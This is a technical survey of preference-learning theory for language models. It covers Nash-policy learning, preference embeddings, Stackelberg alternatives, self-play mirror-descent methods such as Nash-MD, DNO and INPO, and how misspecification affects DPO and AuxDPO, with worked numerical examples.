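J(π_Nash, π_Nash) − min over π′ of J(π̂, π′) ≤ 4 √(2 C_𝒫 log(|𝒫|/δ)/n).

The left side is half the duality gap of π̂. The coefficient C_𝒫 is the largest possible ratio of a candidate's squared error on the Nash policy's win rate against some opponent to its average squared error on pairs like those in the data. It is infinite in the example because the ranking and the cycle agree on every logged pair but disagree on A against C.

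The proof uses realizability at one point. If 𝒫 contains P*, then with high probability the squared errors of P̂ on the logged pairs add up to at most log(|𝒫|/δ), so the second step keeps P*. A policy's cautious score is then never higher than its true result against its worst opponent. Since π̂ has the highest cautious score, its true result is at least as good as the Nash policy's cautious score. π̂ therefore falls short of the Nash policy by at most the gap between the Nash policy's true result and its cautious score, and C_𝒫 bounds this gap. If P* lies outside 𝒫, the proof fails at the start, because even the worst function in the set may be too optimistic.

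### Gathering labels during training

Ye and colleagues expect C_𝒫 to be enormous for real language models, whose long responses make any two policies very different. They therefore give a second algorithm that collects new labels in rounds. In each round, the main policy is the exact Nash policy of the function that best fits all the labels so far. A second policy, the enhancer, is chosen for exploration as the opponent against which the main policy's win rate is most uncertain. This uncertainty is measured by how much the candidates in 𝒫 can differ on that win rate relative to how much they differ on earlier pairs. Labellers then compare m pairs of responses, with one response in each pair from each policy.

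How many rounds this takes depends on the eluder coefficient d, which limits how much uncertainty can turn up over a whole sequence of rounds. It is small when labels for a few kinds of pair settle most of the others. After T ≥ 2d rounds with

m = 18 T log(2T|𝒫|/δ)/ε²

labels each, at least one of the main policies is within ε of the Nash value, with high probability. The squared uncertainties add up to at most d over all the rounds, so in some round the figure is at most d/T, or one half. In that round, even an opponent chosen to be as uncertain as possible was fairly predictable, so the fitted function must have been accurate about every opponent that mattered. The theorem doesn't identify the round. The algorithm picks a policy by testing them all on held-out data.

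Results of this kind often bound regret, the sum over rounds of how far each policy falls short. Ye and colleagues don't state a regret bound, but Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that Ye's result implies one of order √T over T rounds. The average shortfall per round then shrinks like 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

Wu and colleagues reduce the regret to order log T under the same realizability assumption, without an enhancer. They compare a response from the current Nash policy with one from the reference policy. This is enough because the KL penalty prevents any possible Nash policy from giving a response more than e^(1/β) times its reference probability. The same factor multiplies their regret bound, and it is 2.7 for β = 1 but about 22,000 for β = 0.1, so the improvement is clearest when the penalty is strong.

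### Stand-ins for the exact computations

Nobody runs the procedures in these theorems as written. To learn the preference function, Ye and colleagues show a language model the prompt and two responses, labelled A and B, and train it to name the better one. The probability of the answer "A" serves as P̂. They shuffle the order of the responses during training, but *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* objects that the answers can still depend on the order. When they do, the probabilities that each response beats the other, each computed with that response labelled A, don't sum to one. The fitted function is then outside the theorem's class unless one averages over both orders.

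All the algorithms above also need a Nash oracle or something harder. Ye and colleagues replace the oracle with a self-play version of identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO. The policy generates pairs of responses, the fitted preference model picks the winner of each pair, and training pushes the difference between the winner's and the loser's log(π/π_ref) towards a fixed target. The exact minimizer of this loss is the Nash policy of the fitted function, though gradient descent on a large network may not find it. The enhancer is even harder to implement because nobody has a formula for a neural network's uncertainty, so they replace it with the winner of a small tournament among four responses from the main policy. They do not implement the offline algorithm.

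The online version ran for three rounds on a model with seven billion parameters, using another preference model as the labeller. The resulting policy beat one trained by ordinary offline IPO in 78 percent of comparisons. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own, the win rate rose from 9.4 to 17.7 percent. The approximations evidently don't ruin the method. But the offline policies had no fresh labels, and no reward-based method was run online, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of a general preference function from that of newer data.

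### Between a scalar and a free function

An unrestricted function of two responses is expensive to learn and awkward to use. Several groups have looked for classes that allow cycles but still describe each response separately. The vectors in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, called preference embeddings, define one such class. In the smallest version, each response y has two coordinates, (u, w), and the log-odds that y beats y′ are

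s(y ≻ y′) = u w′ − w u′.

Swapping the responses flips the sign of s, so the two probabilities sum to one and the order of presentation cannot matter. If w = 1 for every response and u is the response's reward, then s = r(y) − r(y′), which is the Bradley-Terry model.

The formula equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the angle from the first to the second, measured anticlockwise. A response therefore beats every response whose vector lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own. Three vectors of equal length, 120 degrees apart, form a cycle in which every majority is the same size. Bradley-Terry can't represent a cycle because it places the tips of all the vectors on one horizontal line above the origin, where every anticlockwise step moves left and so can't lead back to the start.

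Two coordinates are still quite restrictive. Suppose that A, B and C form a cycle and that a fourth response, D, is better than all of them, as a correct answer might be better than three differently flawed ones. D can beat all three only if their vectors lie within the same half-turn from its own, but the vectors in a cycle surround the origin, so no half-turn contains them all. Giving each response a second pair of coordinates and adding the two pairs' scores solves this. The second pair can act as an ordinary reward that ranks D highest, while the first represents the cycle. The full model has k such pairs, or blocks. A language model computes the coordinates from its final hidden state, and another component weights each block according to the prompt.

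A model with k blocks can represent any preferences among 2k + 1 responses to a prompt, provided that no preference is unanimous, but not all preferences among 2k + 2. This is because the log-odds for a list of responses form a matrix, with one row and one column per response, whose rank is at most 2k when there are k blocks. The matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning that reflecting it across the diagonal flips every sign, so its rank is always even. One block can therefore handle any three responses, including the transitive example with three probabilities of 90 percent. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, use three blocks and say that the best number depends on the data. Three blocks are enough for any such pattern among seven responses, but not for every pattern among eight.

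*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proves that the model is fully expressive if the number of blocks, k, may grow with the number of responses. This means that suitable vectors exist for any fixed list of responses. Realizability is a stronger condition, because it requires a single network, with k fixed in advance, to produce suitable vectors for every prompt and every response that might come up. Nobody has shown that this condition holds for a real population of labellers, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

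A related class makes the assumption explicit enough to check piece by piece. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, describe each response by a known list of d numerical features, φ(x, y), and set

P*(y ≻ y′ | x) = μ(φ(x, y)ᵀ Θ φ(x, y′)).

Here μ is a known increasing function, such as the logistic, that turns a score into a probability, and Θ is an unknown skew-symmetric matrix of rank at most 2r. This model is equivalent to a preference embedding with r blocks in which the coordinates are linear functions of the features. If one feature is constant, the class includes every Bradley-Terry model whose reward is linear in the features.

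The low rank keeps the class small. With 4,096 features, a linear reward has 4,096 parameters and an unrestricted skew-symmetric matrix has about 8.4 million. A matrix of rank 6, which allows three blocks, has about 24,600, or six times as many as the linear reward. Lee and colleagues use this structure to prove regret bounds. Much of the earlier theory uses features of response pairs, but they prefer features of single responses because in practice a language model supplies only those.

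Realizability now means that the features capture everything that affects people's choices, μ has the right shape, and the true matrix has rank at most 2r. Each condition can fail on its own. For example, if the features leave out whether a citation is real, two answers that differ only in this respect get the same vector, and the model predicts a tie between them at any rank. A scalar reward on the same features would also score them equally. Allowing cycles helps only with conflicts between responses that have different vectors.

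### Is the Nash policy the right target?

Knowing P* exactly doesn't settle how a policy should handle a cycle. The Nash policy randomizes. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) argue that this is undesirable when users need consistent answers. They propose a game in which a Leader gives a response, and a Follower sees it and tries to give a better one. Because the Follower sees the actual response, the Leader gains nothing by randomizing. Without a KL penalty, the Leader can choose the response that does best against its strongest rival. The solution of this game is a Stackelberg equilibrium.

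If the three groups from earlier, with rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, make up 40, 35 and 25 percent of the population, then A beats B 65 percent of the time, B beats C 75 percent of the time, and C beats A 60 percent of the time. The Nash policy answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The Leader always answers A, whose lowest win rate is 40 percent, compared with 35 for B and 25 for C. The Follower replies to A with C, to B with A, and to C with B.

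Pásztor and colleagues see a further advantage when a user can reject an answer and ask for another. Suppose the groups are equal and the user's favourite is A. Independent draws from the Nash policy include A within two tries 56 percent of the time and within three tries 70 percent. If the Leader picks the first answer at random and the Follower picks the rest, the figures are 67 and 100 percent, because the Follower moves around the cycle. This comparison is a little unfair to the Nash policy, because it would also reach 67 and 100 percent if it avoided repeating answers.

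They trained a model with half a billion parameters and used a preference model as the judge. The Leader's answers tied with those of Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues propose for finding the Nash policy, at 50.3 percent. The Follower's answers beat Nash-MD's 59 percent of the time, but the Follower had a first draft to improve on. A better test gives Nash-MD a second turn too. When asked to improve its own answers, Nash-MD made no progress (49 percent), while the Follower improved the same answers 60 percent of the time. I take this as good evidence for training models to revise, but not as evidence against the Nash policy as a target for first answers, where the two methods tied. On a larger model, the Follower followed instructions less reliably than the Leader, with 62 percent accuracy on a standard test against the Leader's 72.

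The best defense of the Nash policy is that its answer probabilities change smoothly with the population, an argument Munos and colleagues had already made against rewards. Suppose the three groups make up 34, 33 and 33 percent of the population. Both reward maximization and the Leader then always answer A. If one percent of people move from the first group to the second, both switch to always answering B. The Nash policy's probabilities for A, B and C change only from 0.34, 0.32 and 0.34 to 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32. A small error in measuring the population therefore does little harm to the Nash policy, but it can completely change a deterministic policy's answer. The Leader also lacks the property that originally motivated the Nash policy, which is that no other policy beats it. In the example with groups of 40, 35 and 25 percent, always answering A loses to always answering C by 60 to 40.

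Munos and colleagues add that randomizing respects the diversity of people's preferences. This seems right when preferences cycle, but not in general. When one response beats every other by a majority, the Nash policy without a penalty always gives that response. In the colour example it always answers blue, even though two people out of five prefer red. With a KL penalty, all of these solutions are somewhat random, including the Leader's. The disagreement therefore matters mainly when preferences cycle and the penalty is weak. The better choice then probably depends on whether it is acceptable in a given application to give different users different answers.

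Changing the target does not relax the assumption about the preference class. Pásztor and colleagues list the need for a well-specified preference function as a key limitation of their method, as it is for Nash learning.

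## The case for direct policy updates, and what the policy class must contain

Several methods avoid assumptions about the preference class by updating the policy directly instead of fitting a preference function. In each round, the current policy generates responses, a labeller compares them, and training makes the winners more likely. These methods also need no Nash oracle, and in the most practical versions a round takes about as much compute as a run of DPO. But they reach the Nash policy through a series of intermediate policies, so the policy class has to contain those too.

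### Small steps in self-play

The simplest update replaces the policy in each round with whichever policy beats it most often. This fails to converge in the cycle from the first section, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 80 percent of comparisons. Starting from "always A", the learner switches to "always C", then to "always B", then back to "always A". Each policy beats the one before it, but none is any closer to the uniform Nash policy.

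Mirror descent takes smaller steps. Let π be the current policy and w(y) = P*(y ≻ π) the win rate of response y against it, leaving out the prompt. The next policy is the π̃ that maximizes

η E[w(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))] − KL(π̃ ‖ π),

where the average runs over responses y from π̃. The first part favours responses that beat the current policy, minus a charge for those that the current policy already gives more often than the reference policy does. The second part keeps π̃ near π, and a smaller step size η keeps it nearer.

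This is the familiar problem of maximizing a reward under a KL penalty, with π in the role of the reference policy, so it has the same kind of exact solution: multiply π(y) by the exponential of η times the bracket. Collecting the powers of π and π_ref gives

π_next(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ) · exp(η w(y)).

The first two factors blend the current policy with the reference policy, and the third shifts probability towards responses that win more often. With η = 1 and β = 0, the probability of a response that wins 60 percent of the time grows by a factor of e^0.2, or about 1.22, relative to one that wins 40 percent of the time.

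Each round therefore has a scalar reward, the win rate against the current policy, but this reward changes whenever the policy does. That change lets the method handle cyclic preferences. While the policy answers A too often, C has the highest win rate, and once C becomes common, B does.

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proposes self-play preference optimization (SPO), which plays the game without a KL penalty. The policy generates several responses, a labeller or preference model compares them in pairs, and each response's share of wins becomes its reward in an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Earlier methods trained two policies against each other, which is unstable and takes twice the memory. Swamy and colleagues show that one policy is enough. Because the game is symmetric, two copies that start out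 identical and learn from the same comparisons stay identical.

Self-play works because low regret makes a mixture of the learner's policies hard to beat. Suppose the learner plays π_1, …, π_T over T rounds and has regret R, meaning that no fixed policy would have won more than R more times against these policies than they won against themselves. A policy wins exactly half the time against itself, so a fixed opponent's average win rate against π_1, …, π_T is at most 1/2 + R/T. This average is also the opponent's win rate against a mixture that picks one of the T policies uniformly at random. So no opponent's win rate against the mixture exceeds 1/2 by more than R/T, which goes to zero as T grows if regret grows more slowly than T.

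However, the guarantee is for the mixture, and using it would mean storing every past policy. Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, avoids this with two changes. It includes the KL penalty, and it measures win rates against the blend of π and π_ref in the update formula instead of against π alone. Each round then multiplies the KL divergence from the Nash policy to the current one by at most 1 − ηβ and adds at most 2η². With steps that shrink at the right speed, the divergence after T rounds is at most

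KL(π_Nash ‖ π_T) ≤ 8/(β²(T + 1)),

so the last policy converges and the learner can discard the others.

In Munos and colleagues' full pipeline, a fitted preference model supplies the comparisons, though the update would work equally well with a human labeller. The blended opponent is a harder practical problem, because normalizing it requires a sum over all possible responses. They suggest blending the current and reference policies' probabilities one token at a time, which is only an approximation. In their summarization experiment, an opponent with a modest share of the reference policy worked better than either policy alone.

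*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) returns to the simpler opponent, the current policy itself. It proves that the last policy of its method, INPO, still converges, with a bound at least four times as large as the one for Nash-MD. At β = 0.1, the Nash-MD bound falls to 0.01 after about 80,000 rounds and the INPO bound after at least 320,000. The main experiments run for three rounds, so the theorems are better evidence about where the updates eventually lead than about how far a realistic run gets.

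### From the update to a regression

Nobody can compute the update's normalizing constant for a language model either, but Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) and INPO cancel it in the same way as DPO, by comparing two responses. Subtracting the logarithm of the update for y′ from that for y gives

log[π_next(y)/π_next(y′)] − (1−ηβ) log[π(y)/π(y′)] − ηβ log[π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)] = η[w(y) − w(y′)].

The left side contains only probabilities that the networks can compute, so one can replace π_next with a candidate policy π̃ and train π̃ until the left side predicts the right side on sampled pairs.

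Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, do this mainly for β = 0. They divide both sides by η and pass them through the logistic function, so that the target for a pair is σ(w(y) − w(y′)), and they fit it with the loss used for classification. The equation holds for every pair of responses, so the pairs can come from any source, including a stronger model. With N pairs in a round, they bound the average squared total variation distance between the fitted policy and the exact update by a constant times

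C_t R² log(|Π|/δ)/N.

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities two policies give to the same set of responses. C_t measures how well the sampled pairs cover the two policies, and R limits how much any response's log-probability can change in one round. This bound applies only to a single round. Rosset and colleagues expect the errors of successive rounds to add to the SPO guarantee, but do not prove it.

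They also point out that an exact update always beats the policy it started from by a margin of at least KL(π_next ‖ π)/η, which they call monotonic improvement. When preferences cycle, however, each policy can beat the last while moving further from the Nash policy. In the three-response cycle with β = 0, if the starting policy is not uniform and gives all three responses some probability, exact updates spiral outwards and the KL divergence from the Nash policy grows in every round.

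DNO needs an estimate of every win rate, which takes many comparisons per response. Rosset and colleagues ran a simpler version. For each prompt, it samples five responses from the current policy, adds one from GPT-4, ranks all six, keeps pairs that are far apart in the ranking, and applies the DPO loss with the current policy as the reference. This loss uses a target of 1 for the winner, whereas DNO's target, σ(w(y) − w(y′)), can never exceed σ(1), or about 0.73. Rescaling the rewards and the step size together brings the two targets closer without changing the exact update, but it worsens the error bound. Keeping only the widely separated pairs limits how much rescaling is necessary. Each round cost about $34,000 for GPT-4's judgments and $6,000 for sampling.

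INPO keeps the KL penalty and needs no win rates. It draws both responses from the current policy, obtains a judgment of which is better, and fits the left side of the equation to the constant η/2, with the winner as y and the loser as y′. For a single pair, this looks wrong. A beats B in 80 percent of comparisons, so the labels for that pair average 0.8 × η/2 − 0.2 × η/2 = 0.3η in A's favour, whatever the current policy is. The labels favour B over C, and C over A, by the same average amount.

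But the left side is a number for y minus the same kind of number for y′, so its values for the three pairs must sum to zero around the cycle and can't all be 0.3η. Least squares therefore can't fit all three pairs exactly, and it weights each pair by how often the current policy produces it. The solution gives each response η times its win rate against the current policy's responses, up to a constant. Zhang and colleagues prove in general that the loss with binary labels and the loss with true win rates differ only by a constant independent of π̃.

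This proof requires both responses to be plain samples from the current policy. In their experiments, however, Zhang and colleagues sample eight responses, run a tournament, and train on the best and the worst. The tournament takes 11 comparisons instead of the 28 needed for all pairs, but the best and worst of eight are not plain samples. The practical versions of both DNO and INPO therefore only approximate the exact update.

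Even with perfect sampling and unlimited labels, the regressions return π_next only if it lies in the policy class. Among all policies that can produce the same responses as the reference policy, π_next is the only one that fits every pair. If the class omits it, the loss is minimized by the policy in the class whose log-ratios best fit the sampled pairs, and more labels only help the learner find that policy more accurately. The error bound for DNO depends on realizability in the same way, because some error can remain with any amount of data if the class lacks the target.

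### What each method assumes about the policy class

Allowing all policies is the easiest way to ensure that the class contains every update. Munos and colleagues prove their theorem for tabular policies, which have a separate probability for each response. Zhang and colleagues allow every policy that can produce the same responses as the reference policy. The update doesn't change which responses are possible, so the updated policy stays in this class. Neither theorem gives the number of labels needed, and Zhang and colleagues leave analyzing finite samples to future work.

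For SPO, Swamy and colleagues instead assume that the policy class is convex, meaning that it contains every random mixture of any two of its policies. They compare the result only with other mixtures of policies in the class. This avoids any assumption about updates, but the theorem requires a learner with low regret over all such mixtures. Hedge, the standard algorithm for this, keeps a separate weight for every policy in the class. Its usual regret bound per round is √(2 log|Π|/T) when payoffs run from −1 to 1. For the 8-billion-parameter network in the first section, where log|Π| was about 89 billion, the bound is useless until T passes about 180 billion. In practice, one trains a single network by gradient descent, and averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their response probabilities.

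The other approach is to limit the policy class and assume that the updated policies stay inside it. This assumption is called mirror-descent realizability, and the three papers that use it to count labels each state it differently.

| | Policies whose update must be in the class | Preference functions used in the update | Form of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosset and colleagues | Every policy the algorithm could produce in a given round | P* only | KL, with no pull towards the reference policy |
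| Huang and colleagues | Every policy in the class | Every function in the preference class | Mixed χ² and KL |
| Nan and colleagues | Every policy in the class that is not too close to the Nash policy | P* only | KL, with a pull towards the reference policy |

The version for DNO is the least demanding in one respect, since it need not hold for policies that the algorithm would never produce. It is also the least precise, because Rosset and colleagues write out the update in their formal assumption without naming the class that must contain it. Their error bound holds only if that class is Π, the policy class over which they minimize the loss.

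Huang and colleagues require much more because their method, an iterative version of χPO, first fits a preference function to logged comparisons and then updates the policy against it. The fitted function isn't known in advance, so the policy class must contain the update for every function in the preference class. With the class of eight preference functions from the first section, each policy could need eight different successors in the policy class, and each successor could need eight more. The preference class must also contain the true preference function. In return, Huang and colleagues bound the duality gap of the final policy, which the DNO theorem doesn't do, and every step of their method is an ordinary regression.

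Huang and colleagues' update also differs in form from the KL update. Write z for the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). The KL update makes the new log z equal to 1 − ηβ times the old one, plus η times the win rate, plus a constant. Their update applies the same rule to z + log z, with payoffs from −1 to 1 in place of win rates. A policy class can contain all the updates of one kind without containing all those of the other.

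Nan and colleagues add deliberate exploration to updates like INPO's. Their method never fits a preference function, so they assume only that the policy class contains the updates under P*. They also exempt from this assumption any policy π for which KL(π_Nash ‖ π) is at most some small ε, and say they relaxed the earlier assumption to accommodate finite classes.

They had good reason to. As long as ηβ is below 1, two different policies never have the same update. Suppose π and π′ did. Then (1−ηβ) log(π(y)/π′(y)) plus η times the difference between y's win rates against π and π′ would be the same number for every response. Take the average of this expression over π and subtract its average over π′. The result must be zero, and the win-rate part of it vanishes by itself because the two directions of every comparison sum to one. What remains is

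(1−ηβ)[KL(π ‖ π′) + KL(π′ ‖ π)] = 0,

so π and π′ are the same policy after all.

The Nash policy of the penalized game is its own update, so no other policy can update to it. When the step size is small enough for the updates to converge, updates from any other policy get ever closer to the Nash policy without reaching it, passing through infinitely many different policies. A finite class can't contain them all, so exact closure is impossible for any real network with a fixed number of bits per parameter, unless it starts at the Nash policy.

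Exempting a region around the Nash policy solves this, because converging updates enter any such region after finitely many steps. A class consisting of the reference policy, its successive updates until they enter the region, and the Nash policy satisfies the relaxed assumption. But writing down this class requires knowing P*. The region also can't be large, because the regret theorem of Nan and colleagues requires ε to be at most a constant divided by the number of rounds.

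### A class with the answer but not the path

A small example shows how much these assumptions add. In the 80 percent cycle with a uniform reference policy, suppose the policy class contains, for every real number θ, the policy π_θ that gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. At θ = 0 this policy is uniform, which is the Nash policy with or without a KL penalty, so the class contains the policy the learner is looking for.

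Now suppose that the current policy has θ = ln 2, and take one step with η = 1 and β = 0.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.571 | 0.143 | 0.286 |
| Win rate against the current policy | 0.457 | 0.414 | 0.629 |
| Exact update | 0.546 | 0.131 | 0.324 |
| Best fit within the class | 0.564 | 0.148 | 0.289 |

A's win rate is 0.5 × 0.571 + 0.8 × 0.143 + 0.2 × 0.286 = 0.457, so its new probability is proportional to 0.571 × e^0.457. C has the highest win rate because the current policy outputs A so often. The update therefore moves probability from A and B to C.

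No value of θ gives the exact update. For every policy in the class, the probability of A times the probability of B equals the square of the probability of C. This holds for the current policy, where 0.571 × 0.143 and 0.286² are both 0.082. For the exact update, the product is 0.071 and the square is 0.105.

A different step size or KL weight does not help. In the class, log π(A) + log π(B) − 2 log π(C) is always zero. Pulling the policy towards the uniform reference only multiplies θ by 1 − ηβ, which leaves this sum at zero, but the win rates add

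η[w(A) + w(B) − 2w(C)] = 0.9η[π(B) − π(A)].

This is zero only when A and B are equally likely, which means θ = 0. Starting from any other policy in the class, the exact update produces a policy outside it. The last row of the table shows what INPO's regression would return with unlimited labels. The regression makes B more likely, even though the exact update makes B less likely.

With exact win rates, a run that starts from the reference policy would never move, because that policy is already the Nash policy here. But a real run estimates the first update from a finite number of noisy labels, so θ will almost certainly be slightly off zero after one round, and from then on the exact update is outside the class.

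Exempting policies near the Nash policy from the assumption does not make this class satisfy it either. The divergence KL(π_Nash ‖ π_θ) equals log[(e^θ + e^(−θ) + 1)/3], which is 0.154 at θ = ln 2. If the constant in the theorem of Nan and colleagues is 1 and the run lasts 100 rounds, only policies with θ between about −0.17 and 0.17 are exempt.

One-shot methods that keep a reward need a weaker condition on the policy class than methods that work through exact updates. χPO, for example, requires only that the class contain the optimal policy for the true reward. The exact-update methods also need it to contain the intermediate policies that their updates produce.

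The update can also leave the policy class when preferences are not cyclic. Suppose Bradley-Terry holds and three responses have rewards 0, 1 and 2. Consider the class of policies with probabilities proportional to exp(k × reward). If the reference policy is uniform, this class contains the reward-maximizing policy for every KL weight. At k = 1, the win rates against the current policy are 0.190, 0.367 and 0.591. They rise by 0.177 and then by 0.224, but log-probabilities in this class always rise in equal steps, so the update leaves the class. Mirror descent on the reward itself would stay in the class, because the reward is the same function in every round and adding a multiple of it to the log-probabilities only changes k. The spacing of the win rates changes with the opponent.

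### The appeal to flexible networks

The natural defence is that language models are far more flexible than a class with one parameter. Rosset and colleagues describe realizability as a mild assumption. In the cycle, one extra parameter fixes the problem. If A and B have separate exponents, the class contains every policy that gives all three responses some probability, so no update can take the policy outside the class. A network with billions of parameters can adjust many responses separately, and each update only reweights responses that the network can already produce.

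There is a case in which one can prove something like this. Take the bilinear model of Lee and colleagues, with d features φ(y) for each response, and replace its logistic curve with a straight line:

P*(y ≻ y′) = ½ + φ(y)ᵀ Θ φ(y′),

where Θ is skew-symmetric and all the values lie between 0 and 1. The win rate of y against any policy is then ½ + φ(y)ᵀv, where v is Θ times the average features of that policy's responses. Take the class of policies proportional to π_ref(y) exp(φ(y)ᵀθ). An update turns θ into (1−ηβ)θ + ηv, so it always stays in the class.

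Here d parameters are enough for any number of responses. The three-response cycle fits this form with two features, which is why one extra parameter was enough. But the result requires win rates to be linear in the features. With the logistic curve they are not, and in the Bradley-Terry example above, an update takes the policy outside a class of exactly this kind.

The defence remains unproved for real networks. Universal approximation results show that, for a given policy, some sufficiently large network comes close to it. But mirror-descent realizability requires one fixed network to represent the exact update of every policy in its class, apart from any exempted by the assumption. Approximate updates might well be good enough in practice, though a proof would have to show how the errors build up over the rounds, and the theorems that assume exact updates don't.

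More flexible policy classes also generally require more labels to learn. The class of all policies is closed under every update, but it is so large that bounds depending on log|Π| are useless when there are 10^500 possible responses. The case for direct policy updates needs a class large enough to contain the updates but small enough to learn from a feasible number of labels. The bilinear model shows that such classes exist for some preferences. We can't tell from this result, or from a transformer's number of parameters, whether transformers, the networks behind language models, provide such a class for human preferences.

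It is also doubtful that each update is a small adjustment. Nan and colleagues' default setting for INPO has β = 0.0025 and 1/η = 0.0075, so η is about 133. If one response's win rate is ten percentage points higher than another's, the first round's update should multiply its probability relative to the other's by e^13.3, or about 600,000. They train for one pass through each round's data with a learning rate of one in a million, which probably stops well short of this target even if the network could represent it. Smaller steps would make each update easier to represent and reach, but the run would need more of them, and the assumption has to hold at every step.

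## What happens when the class does not contain the truth

If the class does not contain the truth, fitting still returns the member that best predicts the labels. The harm depends on which pairs the data contain and on whether the method substitutes this member for the truth once or in every round.

### DPO as a projection

DPO gives each response the implicit reward β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), so every policy class is also a class of rewards. A network with d parameters can express only a d-dimensional set of them, while the space of all rewards has one dimension for every prompt and response. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, conclude that the true reward r* will usually lie outside this set. They prove that with unlimited labels that follow Bradley-Terry, DPO picks the implicit reward r that minimizes

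Σ n(y, y′) KL(P_r*(y ≻ y′) ‖ P_r(y ≻ y′)).

The sum runs over pairs of responses, n(y, y′) is the number of times the data compare them, and P_r is the Bradley-Terry probability under reward r. DPO projects r* onto the set of rewards that the policy class can express. If r* is in the set, the minimum is zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, the projection depends on the counts.

In their example, three responses to one prompt have rewards 2, 3 and 1, and the reference policy is uniform. The policy class is the one from the end of the last section, with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Up to a constant shift, its implicit rewards are t, −t and 0, where t = βθ, and the true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. No value of t makes them match, because the class always places response 3's reward halfway between the other two, while its true reward is the lowest.

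Suppose 90 percent of the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, and the other two pairs get 5 percent each. Response 1 beats response 3 in 73 percent of their comparisons, and fitting that pair alone would give t = 1. The other two pairs both favour response 2 and pull t towards negative values, but they have so little weight that the minimum is at t = 0.60. With β = 1, the policies are as follows.

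| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.00 |
| DPO, 90 percent of comparisons between 1 and 3 | 0.541 | 0.162 | 0.296 | 1.87 |
| DPO, equal numbers of comparisons | 0.205 | 0.481 | 0.314 | 2.17 |
| Best policy in the class for the true reward, with the KL penalty | 0.091 | 0.664 | 0.245 | 2.42 |

With the unbalanced data, the best response loses half its probability, the policy favours the second best, and the average reward falls below that of the untrained model. This happens even though the labels are unlimited and follow Bradley-Terry exactly, the optimizer finds the true minimum, and the reference policy gives each of the three responses equal probability. Gopalan and colleagues state the result for large β, where a linear approximation to the implicit rewards is accurate. In this example the implicit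 rewards are exactly linear in θ, so the reversal happens for every β.

The example depends on the imbalance. If the other two pairs share the remaining comparisons equally, the reversal occurs only when more than about 65 percent of the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. If the uniform reference policy had generated the pairs, all three would be equally common and DPO would favour response 2. The danger is therefore greatest when developers reuse comparisons whose pairs were not sampled from the reference policy.

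### AuxDPO

The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, builds on a property of two-stage training, which first fits a reward and then optimizes the policy against it. When β is large, the policy stays close to the reference policy, and the reward affects the result only through the average of r(y) ∇log π_ref(y) over the reference policy's responses, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's parameters θ. Adding a function δ to the reward therefore makes no difference if the average of δ(y) ∇log π_ref(y) is zero. AuxDPO adds such a δ to DPO's implicit reward and fits θ and δ together. The values of δ account for the part of the true reward that the policy class can't express and that has no effect on the result of two-stage training anyway.

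In the example, the gradients for the three responses are 1, −1 and 0, so the constraint requires responses 1 and 2 to have the same δ. AuxDPO then fits t + c, −t + c and 0 to the true values 1, 2 and 0. The solution, c = 1.5 and t = −0.5, matches all three pairs exactly, so the number of comparisons for each pair no longer matters. With β = 1, the policy gives response 2 about half the time and has an average reward of 2.20.

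This is still well below 2.42, because the best policy in the class has θ close to −1, not −0.5. With β = 10 the two values of θ differ by only about 5 percent, and Gopalan and colleagues prove that the difference approaches zero as β grows. But developers often run DPO with β around 0.1 or below, so the theorem may have little bearing on ordinary training runs.

AuxDPO also has a problem with scale. In practice it has one auxiliary number for each logged response, and a large network has many more parameters than that. If the gradients at the logged responses are linearly independent, only δ = 0 satisfies the constraint, and AuxDPO is the same as DPO. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty on each batch of data and add a rule that keeps δ from shrinking to zero, so the practical algorithm is only loosely related to the one in the theorem.

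AuxDPO nevertheless did well in their experiments. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on the exam questions in MMLU-Pro. The model answered 25.4 percent correctly before this training, 27.1 percent after DPO and 39.3 percent after AuxDPO. When the training data came from MMLU-Pro itself, the scores were 46.6 percent for DPO and 52.0 percent for AuxDPO. They also measured how often a model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. On this measure, AuxDPO improved more than DPO in all twelve comparisons across three models, though IPO improved more than AuxDPO in one.

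AuxDPO also did significantly better than DPO in experiments that trained only the last layer or a small adapter, where one would expect misspecification to be worst. The experiments did not include two-stage training, so we can't tell from them whether AuxDPO reaches the policy it is supposed to imitate.

### What a fitted reward recovers

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove the corresponding result for reward models, without assuming that a true reward exists. The Bradley-Terry training loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average KL divergence from the true preference probabilities to the fitted ones, with each pair weighted by its frequency in the data. Minimizing the loss therefore selects the Bradley-Terry preferences in the class that are closest to the true preferences by this weighted average.

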